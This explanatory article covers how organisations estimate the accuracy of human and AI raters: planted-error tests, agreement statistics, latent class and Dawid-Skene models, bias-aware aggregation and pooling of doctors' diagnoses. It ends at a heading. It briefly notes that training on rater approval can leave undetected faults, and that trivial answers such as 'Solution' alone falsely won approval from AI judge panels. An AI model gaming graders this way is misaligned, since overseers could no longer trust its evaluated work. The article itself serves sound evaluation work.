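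The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the models could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to quote evidence for each, while the human reviewers had no limits on number or format. Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for AI, but it could just as easily have helped the models by making them leave out their weaker points. The scientists may also have recognized the models' criticisms by their fixed format.

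The scientists' comments show why checking criticisms takes expertise. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a procedure for correcting it. A patient reader could have caught the mistake by searching the text. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. A specialist dismissed this because the collaboration keeps such material inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and nobody in the field expects a paper to include it. A rater from another field would probably have accepted the criticism.

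Nobody knows how many flaws the 82 papers contained, so the percentages in the table are not sensitivities. A rough substitute is the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also raises. That share was about 26% for a second human and about 27% for a single AI reviewer. This is a different measure from detection of planted errors, but it also suggests that one reviewer leaves a lot for others to find.

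### How good was the scientists' answer key?

This study uses the scientists' verdicts as its answer key, so their reliability matters. A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28.

The figures are compatible because the scientists accepted most criticisms as correct, so they would agree about 80% of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that gives a much lower estimate of chance agreement when one verdict is far more common than the other. AC1 is 0.82 here, which they describe as almost perfect.

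AC1 is a reasonable choice for describing agreement on a typical criticism, but it is less informative about rejections, which were rare. From the published figures, we can infer that each scientist rejected roughly 11% of the criticisms, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only a little over a third of the time. For identifying bad criticisms from these verdicts, that second figure matters more than either summary statistic.

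The same arithmetic reveals a problem with the popular practice of validating an automatic grader by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Kim and colleagues tried this with models in place of the scientists. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with humans 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two humans agreed with each other (85.8%). But a grader that called every criticism correct without reading it would have matched an individual scientist about 89% of the time.

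Claude is presumably doing something more useful than that, but overall agreement can't show it. A better test would use criticisms that several experts had confirmed to be wrong and count how many the grader rejected. It would also include good criticisms, since otherwise a grader could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Raters can also reject a flawed output without finding its flaw. Suppose a program crashes whenever it receives an empty file, and a rater rejects it because the code looks untidy. The verdict matches the answer key, but the rater may approve another program with the same fault if its code is neat.

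*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that can separate accuracy from agreement. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth combines law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts confirmed which of the long solutions were correct and recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed ones. The datasets can test whether a judge can tell correct solutions from flawed ones and, separately, whether the judge can identify the error.

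In the mathematics and science sets, the judge has to find the first error, so flagging a later step that is wrong only because of an earlier one earns no credit. One part of the programming set contains only arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but fail to identify its actual errors. Anyone who checked only the verdicts would pass all of them.

Recchia and colleagues used the datasets to test AI models, but the distinction applies equally to people. It matters most when the rater's explanation goes to someone who will fix the output, or to a developer who wants to know whether the rater will catch the same fault elsewhere.

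Answer keys like these are hard to make. Experts confirmed that the question and answer choices were unambiguous in only 222 of the 319 medical samples and 120 of the 192 Lojban samples. An organisation that skips this check will penalise some raters for correct answers.

Scoring explanations also requires judging whether two descriptions refer to the same error. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model for this. An organisation that does the same should have a person check a sample of the decisions, because the model's mistakes will look like the raters' mistakes.

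### How to run a planted-error test

A company that employs people to review programs written by an AI agent could test their accuracy by taking programs that senior engineers have already checked and inserting a serious fault into some of them. The company's own bug reports are a good source of faults, since each of those bugs got into a real program. A second engineer should confirm that every fault does what its author intended and look for accidental clues, such as a line in a different style. The company would leave the other checked programs unchanged to measure how often reviewers flag sound work.

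The company would then mix these programs into the normal workload without labelling them, much as English exam boards do with pre-marked answers. It needs a reliable record of which programs contain planted faults so that none reaches a customer. Raters should know that tests take place, but not which programs are tests.

Raters would say whether they approve each program and, if not, what is wrong with it. A flag counts as a catch only if the rater identifies the planted fault. If a rater reports a different problem, an engineer should investigate before marking the report wrong, because the senior engineers may have missed something in the original.

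Small tests give very uncertain results. If a rater catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 69%. Twenty items are enough to show that a rater is catching almost nothing, but not to rank raters of similar ability. A company with few test items will learn more by combining all its raters' results and comparing how often they catch each type of fault.

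Once the company knows its raters' error rates, it can estimate how many flaws are in the ordinary work. The Rogan-Gladen correction does this with

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where specificity is the share of sound items that a rater correctly leaves unflagged. Each rater in the first pair at the start of this section flagged 2% of the outputs, with a sensitivity of 20% and perfect specificity. The formula gives 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%, which is the true share of flawed outputs.

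The correction can be large when specificity is imperfect. Kim and colleagues used this correction when they counted how often two reviewers made the same criticism of a paper. Because they had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, they used GPT-5.4, after testing it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. At that specificity, GPT-5.4 would label about 3.2% of pairs as matching even if none of them did. The corrected estimate for two human reviewers was about 3%, so a small error in the measured specificity could change it a lot. The same error would have a much smaller relative effect on the 21% estimate for two AI reviewers.

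### Planted flaws and natural flaws

A correction based on planted flaws works only if raters catch natural flaws as often as planted ones, and there is reason to doubt that they do. A planted flaw often conflicts with the material around it. If a tester changes one number in a table, a careful rater may notice that it no longer matches the text, even without understanding the subject. But a model that makes a mistake early in an answer may carry it through the rest, leaving no contradiction to notice.

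Planted flaws can also be harder to deal with than natural ones. Few real papers have nine major errors, and a reviewer who finds that many may reasonably give up on the paper before listing them all.

Tests of AI reviewers have used both inserted and real errors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which researchers inserted mistakes into 13 short computer science papers and GPT-4, a model now long out of date, found the errors in seven. They also describe a later study that used retracted papers with known critical errors. Using retracted papers avoids artificial flaws but, like using bug reports, tests only for errors that somebody eventually found.

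A company can check how much this matters by testing its raters on both planted faults and faults from old bug reports. If they catch 70% of the planted faults but only 40% of the reported ones, the 40% is the better guide to ordinary work. Even that may be too high, because faults that nobody has reported are probably harder to see. This is especially likely if the developer trained the model on raters' approval, since that training discourages the faults raters notice and can leave the others in place.

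## Estimating rater accuracy without an answer key

Planting errors takes work, and many organisations have only the verdicts that several raters gave on the same items. A latent class model estimates each rater's accuracy from those verdicts alone. It treats the true verdict on each item as unknown, or "latent", and finds the error rates that best explain how often the raters agree.

Medical statisticians developed these models for diagnoses that nobody could confirm, often because a definitive test was too expensive or risky. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn against assuming that the most senior clinician is always right. That assumption distorts the estimated error rates of everyone else.

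### Working out three accuracies from agreement

Suppose three raters check a large set of outputs. Their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, but nobody knows this. Each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. We can observe only how often each pair agrees, which is 74% for raters 1 and 2, 66% for 1 and 3, and 62% for 2 and 3.

If we took rater 1's verdicts as the answer key, rater 2 would appear 74% accurate and rater 3 66% accurate. Both figures are too low, because rater 1's mistakes count against the other two.

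To avoid this, write each approval as +1 and each flag as −1, and code the true verdicts in the same way. A rater's verdict is then the true verdict multiplied by +1 if the rater is correct and by −1 if not. The average of that multiplier is

a = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1,

so a is 0 for a rater who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect rater.

When we multiply two raters' verdicts on the same output, the true verdict appears twice and cancels out, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. If the raters' mistakes are unrelated, the average product for raters 1 and 2, called m₁₂, is therefore a₁ × a₂. We can calculate m₁₂ without knowing the truth, because it equals twice the agreement rate minus one. The three pairs give

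m₁₂ = a₁a₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = a₁a₃ = 0.32, m₂₃ = a₂a₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a₁²:

a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃) = √0.64 = 0.8.

That is an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give 0.6 for rater 2 and 0.4 for rater 3, or 80% and 70%, and we didn't have to check any outputs to find the three accuracies.

### Why two raters are not enough

Two raters provide only one equation, a₁a₂ = 0.48. Accuracies of 90% and 80% satisfy it, but so do accuracies of about 85% each.

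Real raters also tend to be better at one kind of output than the other, so each needs two error rates. The share of wrong outputs is unknown too. Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data, meaning how often each combination of verdicts occurs:

| Raters | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
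| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Estimating accuracy without an answer key requires at least three raters, and a fourth leaves six spare frequencies for checking the model's fit. With fewer than three, many different sets of error rates can explain the data equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* gives an example. The researchers fitted a model to two tests on 93 wound samples, but did not interpret the results because they changed with the starting values.

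Hui and Walter found a way around this in 1980 by using two tests, the Mantoux and tine skin tests for tuberculosis, on two populations. Each population provides three frequencies, which gives six in total to estimate six unknowns: four error rates and the prevalence of the disease in each population. The prevalences have to differ, or the second population adds no new information. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the method's other assumptions, including that each test is equally accurate in every population.

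An AI developer with only two reviewers could copy this design by having both check outputs from an old model and a new one. But if the new model makes subtler mistakes, the reviewers will catch fewer of them, which violates the assumption that each reviewer is equally accurate on both models' outputs.

Accuracy estimates can be very uncertain even with three raters. Walter and Irwig analysed three experienced readers who checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. Because the condition was rare, the second reader's 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 69%. The sample was too small to show which reader was best at detecting the thickening.

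### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The square-root formula works only for a simple case. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method that handles more raters and more than two verdicts. The method represents each rater by a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the rater gives each verdict for each true verdict. For a rater who approves or flags outputs, the table contains the sensitivity, the specificity, and one minus each.

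The difficulty is circular, because we need the true verdicts to estimate the confusion matrices and the confusion matrices to estimate the true verdicts. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true verdict on each output, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and calculate each rater's confusion matrix, along with the overall share of wrong outputs.
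3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each output is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, suppose the current estimates are that 20% of outputs are wrong and that the raters behave as follows:

| Rater | Flags wrong outputs | Flags right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 20% |

A flags an output that B and C approve. To weigh the two explanations, we multiply the probabilities of everything that happened under each:

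- Output is wrong: 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.0280
- Output is right: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.0288

The probability that the output is wrong is 0.0280 / (0.0280 + 0.0288), or 49%. A majority vote would have approved it, but A rarely flags sound work, so A's flag nearly outweighs two approvals. In the next round of step 2, this output counts as 0.49 of a wrong output and 0.51 of a right one.

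Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure. Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

The number of unknowns grows quickly. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated every patient three times. The model had 60 error rates to estimate. Dawid and Skene tested how stable the results were by refitting the model without some raters or patients.

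### Swapped labels and chance-level raters

Every positive number has two square roots, so a₁ in the three-rater example could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. Reversing the sign of all three values leaves the pairwise products the same, so raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

We therefore can't tell from the data which group of outputs is right. Analysts settle this by assuming that raters are generally better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for doctors judging routine cases, but not if most raters fall for the same kind of convincing mistake. The model would then class the people who were fooled as accurate and the few who weren't as unreliable.

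A rater who guesses causes a different problem. If rater 3 tosses a coin, a₃ is 0, so m₁₃ and m₂₃ are also 0 and the formula for a₁ divides zero by zero. This leaves one equation for the two unknowns a₁ and a₂, as when there were only two raters.

A rater is "better than chance" if they flag wrong outputs more often than right ones, even if they miss most errors. The journal reviewers who found about a quarter of the planted weaknesses would still qualify if they were less likely to report those weaknesses in papers that didn't have them. The method can therefore use raters with low sensitivity, provided they don't tend to miss the same errors.

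### When raters share mistakes

The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true verdict, one rater's errors don't help predict another's. Walter and Irwig call this assumption convenient but often dubious, since clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* adds that tests may also err together because they measure the same substance in the body or because they are all less sensitive when the disease is mild.

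Suppose raters 1 and 2 in the example learned the job from the same person. They are still 90% and 80% accurate, but they are now both wrong on 8% of outputs, compared with 2% if their errors were unrelated. They therefore agree 86% of the time instead of 74%. Nothing else has changed, yet the formula gives very different results:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate with unrelated errors | Estimate with shared errors |
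|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 66% |

The formula treats the extra agreement between raters 1 and 2 as a sign of accuracy, so it produces a lower accuracy estimate for rater 3, the only independent check on the other two.

The estimated accuracies also make us too confident in the verdicts. Raters 1 and 2 agree against rater 3 on 29% of the outputs. If right and wrong outputs are equally common and rater 3's errors are unrelated to the pair's, the pair is wrong on 19% of those outputs, but we would calculate 0.3% from the estimated accuracies. An organisation that sent only uncertain outputs for further checking would miss nearly all of these mistakes.

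We can't detect the problem from these agreement rates, because three unknown accuracies can fit all three rates perfectly. We could detect it only if raters 1 and 2 agreed more than 87.5% of the time, because the formula would then put rater 1's accuracy above 100%.

The asbestos study has the same ambiguity. The second reader had the highest estimated error rates, but Walter and Irwig point out that he may have applied different diagnostic standards, or that the other two readers may have shared errors.

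Estimates made without an answer key cannot detect errors that every rater makes. In the previous section's example, two raters caught the same two of ten flawed outputs and flagged nothing else. If a third rater did the same, only those two outputs would be flawed under the best-fitting model, so the raters' estimated sensitivity would be 100%, when it is really 20%.

### How seriously to take the warnings

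Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for the three-test case and concluded that the estimates have no basis if conditional independence fails. They cautioned against using the method in practice. In the milder journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they asked researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

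Researchers could instead add the dependence to the model, but they need to know its form. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that the estimates are sensitive to the form assumed. According to a summary by NIH, the American medical research agency, it is generally almost impossible to tell from the data which competing model is right.

With four or more raters, a test of fit can be used to check for shared errors, but Walter and Irwig note that it may fail to detect them and that a poor fit can have other causes. van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues also found these tests unreliable for this purpose in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are usually very difficult to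 distinguish with ten or fewer tests.

The assumption that errors are independent sometimes holds. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared ways of identifying a gene variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. The same researchers had earlier reached this conclusion about different laboratories using one method. Independent errors are plausible in laboratory work because a contaminated sample in one building doesn't affect results in another. Two people reading the same persuasive but incorrect answer are much more likely to make the same mistake.

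### Adding a partial answer key

The most dependable remedy is to establish the true verdict for some outputs. According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd later found that confirming even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

In the three-rater example, if experts checked 100 randomly chosen outputs, they would probably find rater 1 wrong on about ten of them, while an estimated accuracy of 99% predicts only one error. The sample should include outputs on which all the raters agreed, because an organisation that checks only the disputed cases will never find the flaws that everyone missed.

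How the statistical model uses the confirmed verdicts also matters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid-Skene with only two raters, both language models, which labelled programmers' comments about their use of AI. It used 400 human verdicts to set the starting values and assumed that the language models were usually right. With only two raters, these choices strongly affect the result because many different solutions fit the data. Keeping the 400 human verdicts fixed in every round would be safer, because the algorithm could not change them.

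*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, when labels are limited, using them to calibrate a whole panel of model judges was usually better than using them to find the most accurate judges and drop the rest. Calibration means adjusting the panel's stated confidence to match how often it is right.

If a partial key is too expensive, an analyst can add dependence terms, which let particular raters share errors. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* used four algorithms to find pneumonia cases in hospital records. Its first model assumed independent errors, and a later one linked the algorithm based on diagnostic codes to two others. The analyst has to choose such links carefully because four raters leave only six spare frequencies, and letting every pair share errors, separately for right and wrong outputs, would add twelve unknowns.

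An organisation can also choose raters who are likely to fail in different ways. For code, it might combine a human reviewer, a model judge and automatic tests. A reviewer may approve a fault because the code looks tidy, but tidiness has no effect on whether a test passes. Using all three makes it more plausible that their errors are independent, though a fault in a rarely used feature could still get past all of them.

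### Estimating the reliability of preference raters

People who rate chatbots' answers for training usually work without an answer key. Developers often reduce several raters' votes to one winner, so a three-to-two result has the same effect on training as a unanimous one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to such votes, aiming to give more weight to reliable raters and less to contested comparisons.

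Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) lets raters judge the first answer better, the second better, or the two tied. Dawid-Skene estimates a confusion matrix for each rater and the most probable verdict on each comparison. A rater's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which contains the estimated chance of giving the correct verdict in each of the three cases. RGPO then drops the estimated ties and gives each remaining comparison a weight based on how strongly the reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild, since a comparison on which they split evenly still gets a weight of 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

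Huang and colleagues used two datasets with over 22,000 comparisons in total. They trained two small language models, each with three existing methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected answers. Adding RGPO improved 32 of the 36 reported results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. Six of the 15 came from one method on one dataset, where training without RGPO had made both models worse.

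The improvement may come partly from removing contested comparisons. On MultiPref, the dataset with identifiable raters, a simple vote produced ties on 12% of comparisons and Dawid-Skene on 29%. To test this, the researchers dropped the comparisons that raters felt least confident about and trained a model on the rest. This raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 45.2%. Dawid-Skene without the extra weighting gave 45.4%, and full RGPO gave 46.6%.

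On that benchmark, simple filtering did almost as well as estimating reliability with Dawid-Skene, but Dawid-Skene had a clearer advantage on a second benchmark that corrects for answer length. A closer comparison would drop the pairs on which raters' votes were most evenly split, because that requires neither confidence ratings nor a latent class model.

The reliability scores should be read with caution. Most of the lowest scores on MultiPref belonged to people who had rated very few comparisons. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on. These six "raters" had different scoring patterns, which suggests that the order wasn't random, but their scores don't measure any individual's reliability.

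Huang and colleagues also claim that a rater who gets many ambiguous comparisons won't be unfairly penalised. That is doubtful, because Dawid-Skene gives each rater one confusion matrix for easy and hard items alike. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty but gives each rater only one ability score. It recommends using GLAD or Dawid-Skene when several models label the same data and kappa is below 0.4.

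### Separating quality from shared biases

Model judges are difficult for these methods because many have similar training and biases. If they all favour long answers, their scores will rise together for long answers whether or not those answers are good. Dawid-Skene has only one hidden variable, the true verdict, to explain why judges agree, so it can treat agreement caused by a shared length bias as evidence of accuracy.

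Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add hidden variables for such biases. Their method begins by measuring how closely each pair of judges' scores move together once the other judges' scores are taken into account. These measurements form a matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which the method splits into two parts:

Θ = S − L.

S contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. L contains broad influences that affect many judges at once, which should include quality. One version of the method, CARE-SVD, assumes the strongest broad influence is quality and combines the scores according to how strongly each judge responds to it. Another version, CARE-Tensor, is designed for yes-or-no verdicts and divides the judges into three groups whose errors appear unrelated. It then compares the groups, much as the square-root formula compares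 three raters.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small open models. They report that it cut error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. That maximum comes from one dataset, where averaging the models' scores achieved most of the improvement. On that dataset, CARE reduced error by about 9% compared with averaging.

The results for yes-or-no verdicts and pairwise preferences show how much the choice of method matters:

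| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three datasets but was about 15 points worse on the two PKU sets. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know which result they had got. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse on three of them.

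CARE still depends on an assumption about which hidden influence is quality. On a set of peer reviews, one of the influences it classed as a bias correlated at 0.49 with review length. If length had influenced the judges' scores more than anything else, CARE-SVD would have labelled length as quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail and suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which influence is quality.

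CARE also reduced the false approval of some deliberately deceptive answers, but did not eliminate it. Majority voting had a false approval rate of 67% for answers consisting only of the words "Thought process:", and CARE-Tensor reduced it to zero. For answers consisting only of the word "Solution", the rate fell only from 56% to 37%.

Better statistical methods can't always make up for shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that Dawid-Skene recovered little of the accuracy that a panel of larger models lost because their mistakes were correlated. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tries to estimate how far to trust each panel decision without an answer key, partly by examining how verdicts vary when the conditions change slightly. This can expose unstable decisions, but it may miss a bias that all the judges share, because their verdicts can stay the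 same when the conditions change.

### What the estimates mean when there is no true verdict

So far, each item has had a true verdict that somebody could in principle discover, but some concepts are less clear. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* says that sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has no real gold standard, and compares it with constructs such as intelligence and trust, which researchers can measure only indirectly. The quality of a chatbot's answer often has no real gold standard either. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", but say they don't mean that one answer is objectively correct.

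The algorithm will still produce accuracy figures, but they can be misleading. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbots' answers disagreed about whether a good answer must say that it comes from an AI. Suppose seven raters judge 100 answers. Five think this disclaimer is optional, two think it is essential, and each applies their own standard perfectly. All seven accept 40 of the answers and reject another 40. The remaining 20 lack only the disclaimer.

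A model with two possible true verdicts fits these data best when its verdicts match those of the five raters who think the disclaimer optional. It classes 60 answers as acceptable and estimates that the other two raters wrongly reject a third of them. If the split were reversed, with five raters thinking the disclaimer essential, the model would class 60 answers as unacceptable and estimate that the other two wrongly approve a third of them. Different raters would then look unreliable, even though the answers and everyone's competence were the same.

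In such cases, a reliability score measures how closely a rater follows the panel's dominant standard. Weighting raters by this score gives the minority even less influence than a simple average would. A developer may want this after deciding which standard to apply, but can't use the algorithm to make that decision.

Allowing a third class of answer would help, because the model could then separate out the 20 disputed answers for someone to read.

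## Pooling independent judgments

Combining several raters' verdicts on the same output usually produces a better verdict than a typical rater's own, even if nobody knows in advance which raters are accurate. The size of the improvement depends mainly on whether the raters make different mistakes.

### Majority votes

Suppose five raters each judge an output correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

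- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right 84% of the time. Three such raters would reach 78% and nine would reach 90%. The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

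The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

This is a practical problem for error detection, because raters can be right about most outputs and still miss most flaws. The journal reviewers in the planted-error tests found between a quarter and a third of the errors. Suppose five raters each catch 30% of flawed outputs, wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and err independently:

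| Rule | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 30% | 5% |
| At least one flag from five raters | 83% | 23% |
| At least two flags | 47% | 2% |
| At least three flags (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |

A majority vote would catch about half as many flawed outputs as a single rater. Acting on two flags does better than the single rater on both measures.

### Averaging scores

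Raters who give scores instead of verdicts can average them. If a single rating has reliability R, the part that all the raters share accounts for a fraction R of the variation, and individual differences account for the other 1 − R. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the variation due to individual differences by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R / (R + (1 − R) / k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

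The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of several raters' average score from R, the reliability of a single rater. The highest R for the three psychiatrists who scored chatbots' answers was 0.30. With that R, the average of five raters would have a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68, and the ceiling on the ratings' correlation with the truth would rise from 0.55 to 0.83. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take ten raters. It would take 41 on the psychiatrists' worst factor, where R was 0.09.

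Adding raters still wouldn't settle the psychiatrists' disagreement over disclaimers. The formula also counts everything the raters share as real quality. If they all overrate long answers, the average will be reliable partly because it measures length.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent raters who would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. To calculate it, score each rater 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one on every output, then find the correlation between each pair of raters' errors. If the average of these correlations is φ,

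effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling. If the errors of k raters have equal variance and an average correlation of φ, the variance of their mean is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The panel is therefore equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent raters.

| Raters | Effective votes if φ = 0.1 | Effective votes if φ = 0.4 |
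|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between raters is φ, the effective number of independent raters can't exceed 1/φ, no matter how many join. At a correlation of 0.4, adding twenty raters to a panel of five raises the effective number by less than 0.5.

The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman-Brown formula, but with φ, which measures the raters' shared errors, in place of R, which measures everything they share. Calculating φ therefore requires an answer key, such as the one from a planted-error test.

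### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Medicine provides some of the best human evidence because many doctors can judge the same case separately. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students list possible diagnoses before seeing the answer. The researchers combined the lists by giving each person's first diagnosis one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. They counted a group as right if the correct diagnosis was among the group's three highest-scoring diagnoses.

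Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Groups of two gained 12.5 percentage points over individuals, and groups of five 17.8.

Some of this improvement could come from longer lists, since a group will often fill all three places while a single doctor may name only one disease. But groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points in the strictest version of the test, where each person contributed one diagnosis and the group could give only one. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* notes another weakness, which is that people had to decide whether each diagnosis matched the correct one. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on this in test cases (kappa = 0.70), and one of them then scored the whole sample.

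Groups without a relevant specialist also beat single specialists working in their own field. The specialists were right on 66.3% of 166 cases, compared with 77.7% for pairs of non-specialists and 85.5% for groups of nine. But non-specialists working alone scored 63.9%, so specialist knowledge gave little advantage on these cases. A task on which specialists do much better than everyone else could easily give the opposite result.

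A radiologist reading a mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, drew groups at random from 101 American radiologists who had separately read 182 mammograms. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it.

The study compared a majority vote with a quorum rule, which recalls a woman once a chosen share of readers vote to recall her. The quorum has to lie between the rate at which individual readers flag real cases and the rate at which they flag healthy ones. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. With one quorum, five radiologists recalled 86.1% of the cancers with about the same false alarm rate as a single reader. With another, they cut the false alarm rate to 22.6% and found about as many cancers as a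 single reader. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

Pooling doesn't improve accuracy on every case. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, analysed the diagnoses that 30 British family doctors made after consultations with actors playing patients. Choosing the most common diagnosis raised accuracy overall but lowered it on 5 of the 12 cases when the doctors worked without diagnostic software. Pooling tended to do worst on the hardest cases, where a wrong diagnosis could be more common than the right one.

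### When a group beats its best member

A group can beat its average member more easily than its best one, but Wolf and colleagues found that their groups beat both. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues then studied when groups beat their best member, in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016). According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, they used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors, and found that a group beats its best member only if the members are similar in accuracy.

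If three independent raters have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80%, their majority is right 93% of the time, more often than any one of them. If the accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker raters can outvote the strongest.

Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, roughly estimated how similar in accuracy readers of lower-back X-rays and MRI scans need to be for a group to beat its best member. They scored each reader by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. Groups of three beat their best reader when the members' scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average. That threshold comes from 27 readers across two studies, so it may not hold elsewhere.

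Even the 79% in the second example is better than the three raters' average of 70%. An organisation that hasn't tested its raters should therefore pool their judgments, since it could only pick one rater at random. If testing shows that one rater is clearly better than the others, relying on that person may work better than pooling.

### Combining probabilities

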